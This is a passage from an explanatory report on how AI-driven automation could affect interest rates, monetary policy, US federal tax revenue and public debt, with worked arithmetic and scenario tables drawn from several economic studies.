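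This does not show that a lower labor share causes lower interest rates. Cho and Williams suggest that common causes, such as slower growth and longer lives, have affected both. They also say that faster growth could raise both the natural rate and the labor share. AI would break this pattern if it sped up growth while reducing labor's share, so we cannot tell from the past relationship which effect on interest rates would be stronger.

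The investment boom and the Fed officials' calls for higher rates support the short-run part of Fornaro and Wolf's account. Whether the natural rate later falls below its starting point depends on how much income moves to savers and whether AI permanently raises growth.

The 1990s offer some support for Warsh's view of inflation but less for lower interest rates. According to Lenzu, information technology raised US productivity growth by about one percentage point for a decade. Fed chairman Alan Greenspan resisted calls to raise rates sharply, and unemployment fell without lasting inflation. But the Fed's main interest rate stayed around 5% or higher, well above inflation, for most of the late 1990s. Technology stocks crashed in 2000 even though Greenspan was right about productivity.

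### When rate cuts stop working

If the natural rate falls too far, a central bank cannot cut interest rates enough to restore full employment. People can keep cash, which pays no interest, so they have little reason to lend at rates far below zero. A liquidity trap occurs when rates reach that limit and spending is still too weak.

In Fornaro and Wolf's main example, the natural rate of 5.5% is the return on machines and other capital, which owners cannot easily sell. To study the trap, they assume that bonds pay five percentage points less, or about 0.5%. When the natural rate later falls, it would push the bond rate below zero, but the central bank in their model cannot cut rates that far. Workers lose their jobs. Firms also invest less, so the economy gains less capacity from AI than it otherwise would have.

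This example overstates how likely a trap is in practice, because Fornaro and Wolf assume the real interest rate can't fall below zero. For actual central banks, the limit applies to the nominal rate, before inflation is subtracted. If people expect 2% inflation, a nominal rate of zero means a real rate of minus 2%. That would be low enough for full employment in the example, unless the shift in income were much larger.

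Cho and Williams's estimate of a 1% natural rate also leaves room for cuts. With 2% inflation, it implies a normal Fed rate of about 3%, so the natural rate could fall by about three points before full employment required a Fed rate below zero. By their ratio, a fall that large would accompany a drop of nearly eight points in labor's share. But in the Great Recession, the Fed cut rates by about five points and unemployment still reached 10%. If displacement had already lowered the natural rate, the Fed would have less room to respond to a financial crisis.

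Such a crisis could also begin with AI investment. According to Lenzu's *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), the biggest US technology companies spent more on investment in the third quarter of 2025 than they earned from operations, then borrowed over $100 billion. If the Fed raises rates to fight inflation, it could cause losses on loans whose repayment depends on future AI profits, but prices may keep rising if it keeps rates low to protect lenders.

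Rate cuts may also fail to help people who lack the skills for available jobs. Advisor Perspectives' *The Fed's Wait-and-See Approach to AI Can't Last* (2025) argues that the Fed's interest rate is "beside the point" when AI replaces certain kinds of workers for good. A displaced programmer may need years of training to become a nurse. In the meantime, cutting rates could increase demand for nurses and raise their pay without giving the programmer a job. This problem doesn't arise in Fornaro and Wolf's model because they assume that workers can do any task that people still do.

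Lower interest rates could still help displaced workers. More spending would create jobs for those able to do them, and employers short of staff would have more reason to train newcomers. In an earlier paper, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), Fornaro and Wolf also argued that running an economy "hot", with strong demand and plentiful jobs, may raise productivity and wages in the long run by encouraging investment. But it could also raise inflation, which was already a problem in late 2026.

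### Why subsidize employment?

Fornaro and Wolf recommend that governments subsidize employment or cut taxes on labor. Either policy lowers employers' labor costs while raising workers' take-home pay, so it can support spending without adding to inflation the way a rate cut might.

In the earlier example, workers' share of income fell from 60% to 57%. Suppose the government pays 5% of every wage and collects the money from owners. On output of $100, employers pay $57 for labor, the government adds $3, and workers again receive $60. If investment and the real interest rate stay fixed, the subsidy raises output from $93 to slightly more than $100, almost as much as the existing machines and a fully employed workforce can produce.

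The subsidy also nearly eliminates the early rise in prices. Without it, prices had to rise by about 4.6% to make labor cheap enough for firms to employ everyone. A 5% subsidy lowers the cost of labor directly, so real wages do not have to fall.

Giving workers $3 in cash would also increase their spending. But it would not reduce employers' costs, so prices would still have to rise to keep everyone employed in the early years. Cash does, however, reach people without jobs, whom a wage subsidy helps only if someone hires them.

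Subsidies are less useful when the economy is already at full employment. Workers would spend more, so the central bank would have to raise interest rates to prevent inflation. Higher rates would reduce investment in the machines that make automation productive. In a slump, the same subsidy encourages investment because firms can sell more. US unemployment was low and inflation was high in late 2026, so a large permanent subsidy would have risked raising rates and reducing investment, although weak hiring could change that.

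A subsidy could also slow automation. Fornaro and Wolf assume the subsidy is too small to do this. With their numbers, machines start out about 23% cheaper than workers for the tasks they can do, so a 5% subsidy doesn't change which tasks firms automate. But real savings vary from task to task, and a firm that expects to save only 3% by using AI would keep its workers if the government paid 5% of their wages. That might protect employees from so-so automation, but the government would also be paying to keep some people in work that AI could do for less.

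A government could cut the payroll taxes it already collects instead of creating a new subsidy. In the US these come to 15.3% of most wages, split equally between employers and employees, so a cut of five percentage points would remove about a third of the tax. Congress made a smaller cut in 2011 and 2012, lowering employees' payroll tax by two percentage points to support spending after the Great Recession.

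Where the government gets the money is as important as how it spends it. In the model, the government taxes only owners and takes a fixed sum regardless of how much they invest. If it taxed workers instead, they would lose what the subsidy gave them and spend no more than before. Borrowing the money would avoid that problem during a slump, but the government would have to pay interest later.

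## Does tax revenue fall when income moves from wages to profits?

In the United States, federal revenue falls relative to the size of the economy, because the government collects less from a dollar of profit than from a dollar of wages. It may also fall in dollars, depending on how much AI adds to growth. Researchers who reach opposite conclusions about AI and the federal budget disagree mostly about that growth and about whether displaced workers find new jobs.

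### What US revenue rests on

Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, calculate that 84% of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. Wenger, in a brief RAND published three months later, says that taxes on labor generate about two-thirds. Both figures can be right, because people also pay individual income tax on interest, dividends, capital gains and the profits of unincorporated businesses.

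The gap between the two figures is about what one would expect. Individual income taxes bring in about 49% of federal revenue and payroll taxes about 36%, according to Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* (2026). Payroll taxes fall entirely on earnings from work. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income on Americans' tax returns, which puts income tax on wages at about 33% of federal revenue. Adding the 36% from payroll taxes gives 69%, close to Wenger's figure. Price and Suresh overstate the case when they describe all individual income tax as a tax on labor income.

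A third estimate, from the Washington think tank Brookings, is about three-quarters, based on 2023 data from a congressional report. The estimates may differ partly because of how researchers classify the income of people like a lawyer who owns a share of her firm. Her income is partly pay for her work and partly profit, and nobody can say exactly how much is each.

Corporate income tax supplies about a tenth of federal revenue. Most of the rest comes from individual income and payroll taxes, with a small share from tariffs and from taxes on fuel, alcohol, tobacco and large estates. Unlike most rich countries, the US has no national sales tax, although most states have one.

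### Why profits bring in less

The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, while the corporate rate is 21% and the top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8%, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* points out. But comparing 37% with 21% exaggerates the difference, because the government can tax the same profit twice. If a company earns a $100 profit, it pays $21 in corporate tax. If it then distributes the other $79 as dividends, its richest shareholders owe 23.8% of that, or about $19. The total is about $40, roughly what the government collects on an extra $100 of a top earner's salary, including Medicare tax.

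The government often collects the second tax late or never. If the company keeps the $79 to build data centers, its share price should rise, but its shareholders owe nothing yet. The gain may become taxable if they sell (Fortune, 2026). At 5% interest, a 23.8% tax that arrives in 20 years is worth as much to the government as a 9% tax today. If a shareholder dies before selling, the tax on the gain up to that point never comes due, and the heirs owe tax only on later gains.

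Retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which are exempt, hold a lot of stock, as do foreigners, who owe little or no US tax on it. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated in 2020 that only about a quarter of US corporate stock sits in accounts whose owners pay US tax on dividends and gains every year. At that proportion, the government would collect about $26 of the company's $100 even if it paid out everything it could.

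That is still not far below the tax an ordinary well-paid worker generates. A single person earning $100,000 in 2026 generates about $28,000 in federal income and payroll taxes, including the employer's half of the payroll tax. The rest of the tax gap between wages and profits comes mainly from deductions that reduce a company's taxable profit. Under the tax law of July 2025, a company that makes $100 and spends $60 of it on servers is taxed on only $40 that year, so it pays $8.40 instead of $21. It can't deduct those servers again later, but if it buys more servers every year, it can keep postponing much of the tax. Companies can also lower their US tax bills by moving patents and software rights to foreign subsidiaries, a practice Price and Suresh want Congress to end.

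Local governments benefit more from capital than the federal government does, because they tax property. Fortune reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because the data centers paid so much property tax.

### How much growth would make up the difference?

A simple formula shows how growth and the labor share combine:

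revenue = output × [labor tax rate × labor share + capital tax rate × capital share]

Suppose the government takes 30% of labor income and 20% of capital income. If output is $100 and workers receive 57% of it, revenue is 30% of $57 plus 20% of $43, or $25.70. If workers' share falls to 52%, revenue drops to $25.20. Output would have to grow by about 2% to bring revenue back to $25.70.

The result depends on how much tax the government collects on the income that leaves workers' hands. With labor income still taxed at 30%, the same five-point fall has these effects:

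| Tax rate on capital income | Revenue at a 57% labor share | Revenue at a 52% labor share | Growth needed to keep revenue level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.0% of output | 30.0% of output | none |
| 20% | 25.7% of output | 25.2% of output | 2.0% |
| 10% | 21.4% of output | 20.4% of output | 4.9% |
| 0% | 17.1% of output | 15.6% of output | 9.6% |

Rates of 30% and 20% are too high for federal taxes alone, which raise about 17% of GDP, but the ratio between them is about right. If labor receives 57% of income and generates two-thirds of revenue, as Wenger says, the average federal rate is about 20% on labor income and 13% on all other income. The growth needed is still 2%, because it depends only on the ratio. The 13% figure probably overstates the tax rate on capital a little, since it includes tariffs and fuel taxes.

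Growth of 2% would keep revenue the same in dollars, but revenue would still fall relative to GDP. At the federal rates, the five-point fall in the wage share costs about a third of a percent of GDP, or $100 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Growth doesn't change that percentage, because it raises revenue and GDP by the same proportion. The loss matters if public costs grow with the economy. Hospitals, for example, have to raise nurses' pay when other employers raise theirs.

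Tax revenue can rise even as it falls as a share of GDP. In the extreme scenario for 2030 that Tabarrok discusses, labor's share of income drops by about 15 percentage points, but the economy is a third larger. If wages were taxed at 30% and profits at 20%, revenue would be about 25% higher than without AI, but it would fall from 26% of GDP to 24.5%.

Weak demand can reduce revenue much more than the gap between tax rates on wages and profits. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, the labor share falls by three points. At the same illustrative rates, this would lower revenue by about 1% if output stayed the same. But output also changes, so revenue rises by about 9% if the central bank keeps everyone employed and falls by about 8% if the economy slides into a slump.

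### A boom that favors capital

In July 2026, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a research center that models US fiscal policy, projected how AI could affect federal revenue under current tax law. According to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, they found that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion by 2030, putting revenue 3.3% above the Congressional Budget Office's baseline. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, so the shift toward capital offsets about half of the revenue that growth would otherwise add.

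In this scenario, the economy grows 3.3% a year, which matches the percentage gain in revenue only by coincidence. In a second scenario, AI adds slowly to growth and federal revenue in 2030 hardly changes.

Iselin and Nunn's figures also suggest that a boom could raise revenue but lower it as a share of GDP. Assuming revenue would grow about as fast as the economy if income shares stayed constant, their rapid scenario implies an economy 6–7% larger in 2030 than in the CBO's baseline. Four years of 3.3% economic growth would produce about the same gap, since the CBO expects a little under 2% a year. Revenue would be only 3.3% higher than in the baseline, so it would be about 3% lower relative to GDP, a loss of roughly half a percent of GDP. Iselin told Axios that without big changes to capital taxes, Washington would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table".

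An article in the magazine Reason (2026) estimates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth each year would raise annual revenue by $834 billion by 2036, though by less if the gains went mostly to owners of capital. If that shift halved the increase, as it does in the Yale estimate, revenue would rise by about $417 billion. The article adds that AI could help the government find people who cheat on their taxes, which would raise revenue even without growth.

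Harris, Overcash and Mehrotra also count the shift from labor to capital among five reasons why AI would help the budget less than an ordinary rise in productivity. Neither their work nor Yale's suggests that revenue would shrink during a boom. But the extra money would be small compared with the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO already expects in 2030, which is about ten times Yale's $216 billion.

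A change in how wages are spread among workers could raise or lower revenue. The US taxes high salaries at higher rates, so revenue rises if AI makes well-paid people even better paid and falls if AI narrows the gap between them and everyone else. Iselin and Nunn treat this effect separately from the fall in labor's share.

### How far would the labor share have to fall?

ITIF argued in May 2026 that AI is unlikely to destroy the tax base, because labor's share of income would have to fall implausibly far. ITIF assumes that the economy keeps growing at its average pace for 2004 to 2024, which raises revenue each year. For revenue to stay below its original $4.7 trillion, the labor share would have to keep falling after the first-year drop from 57% to 52% mentioned earlier, reaching 47% in the second year and about 21% by the tenth.

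ITIF's model taxes labor income at 17% and collects nothing extra on the income that moves to capital, so each $100 that moves from wages to profits costs the government $17. The 17% appears to be the income tax rate of a single worker on average pay. The model understates the loss by leaving out payroll taxes and overstates it by leaving out taxes on profits. At average federal rates of 20% on wages and 13% on profits, the loss would be about $7. With ITIF's growth rate, the labor share could then fall by about 11 percentage points in a single year before revenue fell in dollars.

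ITIF therefore understates its own case on its chosen measure. But revenue in dollars includes inflation. When the labor share is constant, the model's revenue rises about 4.5% a year, which matches US growth before subtracting inflation. More than half of that increase only covers higher prices, including the prices the government pays. After inflation, the economy grows about 2% a year, and a five-point fall in the labor share would be enough to stop revenue from growing.

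Dollar revenue is even less informative over a longer period. After ten years of 2% growth, the economy is 22% larger, so the labor share would have to fall to about 11% to bring inflation-adjusted revenue back to where it started. A government could have serious trouble paying for pensions and health care long before that.

ITIF's strongest evidence is that, by its measure, the labor share has fallen by an average of just 0.1% a year over 73 years, despite industrial machinery, computers and the internet. If it fell by a tenth of a percentage point a year in a $30 trillion economy, federal revenue would drop by only about $2 billion each year. ITIF expects AI to follow the same pattern because it thinks displaced workers will find new occupations. Most of them probably would, but perhaps at lower pay, like the Pennsylvania workers of the 1980s. The historical average also doesn't rule out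 a faster decline if AI takes over many kinds of work at once.

ITIF also assumes that the economy keeps growing normally while labor's share of income falls sharply. A five-point fall in that share in one year would probably come with mass layoffs, and revenue can shrink quickly in a recession. Federal revenue fell by about 18% between 2007 and 2009, partly because Congress cut taxes but mostly because wages, profits and capital gains dropped.

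### If displaced workers find no new jobs

Price and Suresh focus on the possibility that ITIF considers unlikely. Their four scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell AI for about what it costs to run. They apply these scenarios to an economy where AI displaces 10% of the workforce and to a hypothetical one where it replaces all human labor.

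The formula gives a rough idea of why the scenarios differ. Suppose AI takes over work that earns 10% of all wages, or $5.70 of an output of $100. Ignore the cost of computing, and keep the tax rates at 30% and 20%. Under monopoly pricing, the $5.70 becomes profit. If companies sell AI at cost, customers pay $5.70 less for the same products. These are illustrations and not Price and Suresh's own results:

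| | Monopoly prices | AI at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find no new jobs | revenue falls 2% | revenue falls 7% |
| Displaced workers find jobs at their old pay | revenue rises 4% | no change |

If AI is sold at monopoly prices and displaced workers find no new jobs, the government loses only the difference between the tax on the lost wages and the tax on the profits that replace them. If AI is sold at cost and there are no new jobs, the government loses the tax on $5.70 of wages and has no new profits to tax. If all displaced workers find equally paid work, the economy produces more than before, and the government taxes the extra profit unless lower prices pass the whole gain to customers.

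By the same arithmetic, replacing all human labor with AI would cut revenue by 22% if AI were sold at monopoly prices and by two-thirds if it were sold at cost. The 22% estimate assumes that owners spend or invest everything they receive, which is doubtful in an economy without wages. The two-thirds estimate assumes that total spending in dollars falls by as much as wages do.

Price and Suresh conclude that the fiscal shock would be as bad as a recession even if displaced workers eventually found jobs with similar pay. This is more pessimistic than the table's estimate for workers who find new jobs, which leaves out the time they spend looking. If a tenth of workers were each out of work for six months, total wages would be 5% lower that year. That would reduce revenue by about 3%, before counting the sales businesses would lose when those workers spent less.

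They also find that higher corporate tax receipts would not make up for the lost taxes on labor, even if AI monopolists turned most of the lost wages into profit. To match the rates on labor, the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double from 21% to 42%, which is close to the top rate on salaries. A smaller increase would be enough if more shareholders paid tax on their dividends and capital gains.

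The speed of displacement matters as much as its extent. The RAND brief estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. If 15% of wages became profits over that time and no displaced worker found another job, revenue would end up about 3% lower relative to GDP. But if the economy still grew by 2% a year, it would be a third larger by then, and revenue would be about 30% higher after inflation. The same displacement within two years would probably cause a recession, and revenue itself would fall.

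### Why high earners matter most

According to the brief, AI will probably hit highly paid workers hardest, including lawyers, analysts, software developers and people in finance. One such worker can generate more federal tax revenue than several people on ordinary pay. Under the 2026 rules, an unmarried worker earning $250,000 generates about $82,000 in federal income and payroll taxes. Five unmarried workers earning $50,000 each have the same total pay but generate about $57,000.

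The difference comes entirely from income tax. The worker earning $250,000 pays about $51,000 in income tax, while the other five pay $19,000 combined. The five pay more in payroll taxes, because the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of each worker's pay. Losing high earners would therefore hurt the general budget more than the fund that pays for Social Security.

Taxes can also fall by a larger percentage than pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. The product manager in the Citrini scenario goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as a driver. Her pay falls by 75%, while the federal taxes on it fall by 83%, from about $59,000 to $10,000. A study that counted her as reemployed would miss almost all of the loss.

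The 10% illustration above, which assumed a 30% tax on all wages, therefore understates the risk. In the case with monopoly prices and no new jobs, revenue would fall by about 4% instead of 2% if the displaced workers' pay had been taxed at 40% and the resulting profits were taxed at 21%.

But World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* says that federal revenue rises under current law when more income goes to the people with the highest incomes. Both this and RAND's warning can be true because they are about different events. A law partner who uses AI to handle twice as many cases earns more and pays a higher rate on the extra income. If AI replaces her junior colleagues and she keeps their salaries as profit, she may pay more tax on that income than they did, since partners in law firms pay individual income tax on their profits. If the savings instead raise the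 share price of a large AI company, the government may not collect any tax from its shareholders for years.

The top tenth of taxpayers pay roughly 70% of federal individual income tax, so both effects can be large. That tenth includes salaried employees whose jobs AI could replace and people who own the companies that would profit. Neither RAND nor Yale can know yet how many of those employees would lose their jobs, or how quickly the owners would sell shares. Employment figures don't resolve this uncertainty either, because the clearest effect of AI so far is on people in their early twenties, who pay relatively little tax.

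### When prices fall

Governments collect taxes in dollars, so cheaper products can reduce revenue even if people consume as much as before. Suppose an accountant charges $300 to prepare a tax return, and an AI service then does it for $10. The customer saves $290, but that saving is not taxable income, so the government loses the tax on nearly all of the accountant's fee.

The government may get the money back if the customer spends the $290 elsewhere. A restaurant that receives it pays wages and earns a profit, and both are taxable. The loss lasts only if total spending falls, for instance because thousands of displaced accountants also eat out less. Price and Suresh warn that GDP in current dollars, and federal revenue with it, could then fall even if the economy produced just as much.

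Competition makes a fall in tax revenue more likely, because new firms using cheap AI can undercut existing ones until there is little profit left to tax. Customers then gain the most, through lower prices, and the government gains the least.

Lower prices would also reduce some public costs, such as software and perhaps medical tests. Other costs would not fall. Social Security checks rise with inflation but do not shrink when prices fall, and the government would owe the same interest on its existing debt. Price and Suresh recommend using monetary or fiscal policy to stabilize total spending in dollars, but warn against adding too much debt. If the central bank succeeded, cheaper AI services would come with higher prices for other things, and tax receipts would hold up better.

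There was no sign of such a problem in late 2026, when inflation was still the Fed's bigger worry.

### Profits that leave the country

*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under six sets of assumptions. Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat in the most favorable case and up to 15% lower in the least favorable one. The US has one advantage in collecting taxes on AI, since many of the largest AI companies are based there.

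Part of the loss comes from profits that go abroad. If a law firm in Lyon replaces a €60,000 employee with a €20,000 subscription to an American AI service, France can still tax the €40,000 saving if the firm keeps it as profit, but it can tax little of what the American company earns from the other €20,000. The US may tax some of that money instead, unless the company books the profit in a third country with lower rates.

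Ieong and colleagues stress that their results are not predictions and that countries will differ. Most OECD countries have a national sales tax, which raises some revenue from household spending, including spending by owners of capital. It raises less if people lose their wages and buy less, or if they replace things they used to pay for with free AI services.

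## Would faster growth lower US public debt anyway?

Faster growth from AI would probably leave federal debt lower relative to the economy than currently forecast, even if many people lost their jobs. But debt would still rise in most projections, and much of the improvement depends on Congress letting pensions and spending on public services grow more slowly than other incomes.

### The forecast without an AI boom

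In its February outlook, CBO (2026) projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 and 175% in 2056. The previous high was 106% in 1946. The primary deficit, which leaves out interest, shrinks slightly over the first decade, from 2.6% of GDP to 2.1%. The total deficit still grows from 5.8% to 6.7%, because net interest costs rise from $1.0 trillion a year to $2.1 trillion, according to the House Budget Committee (2026).

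These figures assume that Congress doesn't change current law. *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) estimates that debt would reach 211% of GDP by 2056 if Congress extended the temporary tax cuts of 2025 and maintained government services. CBO also finished its projections before the Supreme Court ruled some of the new tariffs illegal, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*.

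CBO's forecast assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, which would make the economy roughly 1% larger by 2036. According to Quartz, the agency expects the effect to be gradual because businesses take years to build new technology into their work. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects a slightly larger gain, with GDP 1.5% higher by 2035.

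Both estimates predate AI's progress in 2026. Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he would now assume a bigger boost, though he doubts anyone can know the right number. Recent data don't establish the size of the boost either. Output per hour has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% in 2013–2019, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the pattern across industries doesn't look much like the effect of a new technology.

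### Four scenarios for 2056

Elmendorf and his co-authors, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner, worked out what a bigger boost would do to the debt if Congress changed nothing. Dynan and colleagues add the effects in this table to those already in CBO's forecast, and don't say how likely each scenario is:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | GDP after 30 years | Reduction in workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
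|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | none | as forecast | none | no extra income | 175% of GDP |
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 points | 16% higher | none | everyone, in proportion | 136% |
| 2. Unequal gains | 0.5 points | 16% higher | none | the top fifth by income | 126% |
| 3. Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 points | 16% higher | 2% | the top fifth | 126% |
| 4. Major permanent job loss | 1 point | 35% higher | 6% | owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

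Even the smaller boost would be unusual if it lasted 30 years. It would raise total factor productivity growth from 1.1% to 1.6% a year, and a column in The Spokesman-Review notes that the US has stayed below 1.5% for most of the past half century.

Debt is 39 points below the baseline in the first scenario and 49 points below it in the second. The extra 10 points come mainly from taxes. Households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households, so the government collects more when all the new income goes to them. By 2056 that income is about 14% of GDP, and the higher rate brings in an extra 0.7% of GDP a year. Over 30 years, the extra revenue lowers debt by roughly 11 points. Higher spending on Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, offsets part of this because more people qualify for it than in the first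 scenario.

The third scenario has the same debt as the second because Dynan and colleagues assume that other people make up for the roughly 3 million who are out of work at any time, by working longer hours or becoming more skilled. GDP and labor's share of income therefore don't change, and the researchers don't estimate the debt separately. In a column for World Commerce Review, they write that displacement could impose large costs on workers "without independently changing the government budget outlook".

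If nobody made up for the missing work and GDP ended up 2% lower, revenue would fall by about 0.35% of GDP a year once the job losses were complete. With the losses spread over the first ten years, as in the scenario, and government spending unchanged, that would add about 9 points to the debt by 2056 and cancel most of the advantage over the first scenario.

In the fourth scenario, growth is twice as fast, which by itself would lower the debt by about twice as much. But all the new income goes to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. Dynan and colleagues put the rate at 15%. They average 10% for new investments that only just cover their cost of funding with 28% for other returns, then subtract a few points for evasion. If the new income were taxed at 25.9%, the debt would be 94 points below the baseline, or 81% of GDP. At 15%, it is only 49 points below. Each extra percentage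 point of tax on the new capital income lowers the debt by about 4 points of GDP.

The last three scenarios end at the same figure by coincidence. Dynan and colleagues pair major job loss with twice the growth they pair with modest job loss, and assume that extra machines replace everything the displaced workers used to produce, so major job loss doesn't hurt the budget more. They also leave out the tax lost when income moves from those workers to the owners of the machines, arguing that low-paid workers' income may be taxed at no higher a rate than capital income. But $100,000 of capital income taxed at 15% generates only a little over half as much federal tax as a single worker's salary of the same size, so the omission matters if AI mainly replaces well-paid people.

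### Why most of the savings come from spending

In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Only 2 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, and the other 7 come from the combined effect of growth and interest rates on existing debt.

Revenue contributes little because it grows at about the same pace as the economy. Rising incomes push some people into higher tax brackets, but after 30 years this adds just 0.14% of GDP to annual revenue.

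One reason spending lags is that Social Security pensions are only partly tied to wages. The law links a new retiree's pension to past wages, so faster wage growth raises it, but after that the pension rises only with prices. If AI sped up growth by half a percentage point just after someone retired, workers twenty years later would earn about 10% more than they would have without AI, but the retiree's pension would buy no more than it would have without AI.

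Other savings depend on forecasting conventions. CBO's method holds Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years, even if the economy grows faster. Dynan and colleagues also assume that discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year for areas such as defense, research and transportation, only keeps up with inflation over that decade. This spending falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. The difference would be about $500 billion a year in today's economy, though some of the decline is already in the baseline.

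Small differences build up over time. If noninterest spending fell behind by a gap that grew steadily to 2% of GDP after 30 years, debt would be 30 percentage points of GDP lower, before counting any interest saved.

Voters may not accept this, because the country would be richer but retirees would have fallen behind workers and public services behind private ones. Dynan and colleagues point out that, relative to GDP, federal revenue has shown no trend for six decades and defense spending has shown none for three. If Congress kept all noninterest spending at the same share of GDP as in the baseline, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain, and debt would reach 166% of GDP.

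The actual figure would probably be somewhere in between. Under current law, existing pensions grow more slowly than wages, and Congress would have to vote to raise them faster. Discretionary spending is less certain to fall relative to GDP, since Congress sets it every year.

The last technology boom is a discouraging precedent. Growth in the 1990s raised annual revenue by 2.2% of GDP, but the gains eroded within a decade (Bove, 2026, *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*). In January 2001, CBO projected $5.6 trillion of budget surpluses over the next ten years, and Congress passed a large tax cut within months. Economists at Deutsche Bank have warned that faster growth could again encourage "fiscal giveaways".

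### How higher interest rates offset growth

The debt ratio changes each year by roughly this amount:

change in debt ratio = primary deficit + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the primary deficit is 2% of GDP, and the average interest rate on the debt and economic growth, including inflation, are both 4%. Debt then rises by 2 percentage points of GDP a year. If growth increases to 4.5%, debt rises by only about 1.5 points. But if the interest rate also increases to 4.5%, debt again rises by 2 points. In that case, faster growth slows the rise in debt only if it also reduces the primary deficit.

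CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth, since faster growth tends to raise the natural interest rate. The government pays the new rate only as it replaces old bonds or borrows more, so growth is ahead of interest costs for some years. If rates didn't rise at all, debt in the first scenario would be another 12 points lower after 30 years.

A larger rise in interest rates could outweigh the benefits of growth. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Alternative Long-Term Budget Projections* describes tests that CBO ran on its 2023 forecast, which projected debt of 181% of GDP in 2053. Raising productivity growth by half a percentage point reduced that to 137%. In a separate test, the average interest rate on federal debt rose to 5.8% by 2053 instead of 4.0%, and debt reached 231%, so the higher rates added more debt than the faster growth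 removed.

A Washington Examiner article argues that AI could increase the deficit, because higher interest rates and health care costs would outweigh the gains even if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.7% a year. This is possible if rates rise a lot. But Dynan and colleagues also assume higher rates, and Medicare costs that grow with the economy after the first ten years, and in their projections debt still ends up well below the baseline.

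Interest rates could also rise less than CBO expects, as they do in Wachter and Wachter's model. Dynan and colleagues add that an AI boom might hold rates down by attracting foreign savings, or push them up further by requiring heavy investment in computers and energy.

### If the extra output goes unsold

Every reduction in debt in these scenarios depends on the economy selling what it can produce. That assumption is least safe in the fourth scenario, because all the new income goes to people who save much of it. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that demand could then fall short of potential output permanently, not only in recessions, but they don't estimate the effect on the debt.

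The effect could be large. In Fornaro and Wolf's main example, the gap in output between full employment and a slump is about as large as the 16% gain in GDP that the first three scenarios build up over 30 years.

If owners of capital saved so much that demand stayed weak, low interest rates would probably let the government borrow cheaply, which would offset some of the harm to public finances. But the government would also lose tax revenue and face pressure to borrow more to help people find work.

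The scenarios exclude the cost of any such response, support that Congress might introduce for displaced workers, and AI's effects on national security and trade. Elmendorf told The Center Square that faster growth can improve the budget "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions", but he neither expects nor recommends inaction.

### What disruption would cost

Pringle (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix* that Musk has called AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis". The Brookings paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* by Harris and colleagues tests that idea over ten years. They first simulate a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity that resembles earlier ones. They then simulate a version that disrupts the labor market, one that improves health, and one that combines all three.

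In the first simulation, the annual deficit falls from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036, and the government runs a primary surplus. Harris and colleagues also put the improvement at about 5 points, apparently relative to the 6.7% deficit that CBO forecasts for that year. In dollars, the deficit is $2.2 trillion lower.

Five effects of AI then take back between half and two-thirds of the improvement:

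- People live longer, which adds up to 3 million people of retirement age by 2036.
- About 6 million fewer people work, and more of them need income support.
- Income moves from wages to more lightly taxed capital.
- Higher interest rates add about $60 billion a year to the cost of the debt.
- An arms race in AI adds more than $350 billion to defense spending over the decade.

The last two together average about $95 billion a year, under a tenth of the $1.1 trillion or more that disappears. Longer lives also add costs, but 3 million more retirees, at about $42,400 in benefits each, would add only around $130 billion a year in today's money. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the labor market and the tax base.

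With half to two-thirds of the improvement gone, the deficit in 2036 would be roughly 4.3% to 5.1% of GDP. That is below today's 5.8% but above the 3.8% average of the past 50 years.

A May 2026 report by the Yale Budget Lab reaches similar results with a simpler model. It assumes that productivity grows 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The outcome depends on how many people stop working and how much help they get:

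| Yale scenario | Debt in 2035 |
|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118% of GDP |
| AI surge with full employment | 100.3% |
| AI surge, fewer people working, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | about 108% |
| AI surge, fewer people working, about $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | 112% |

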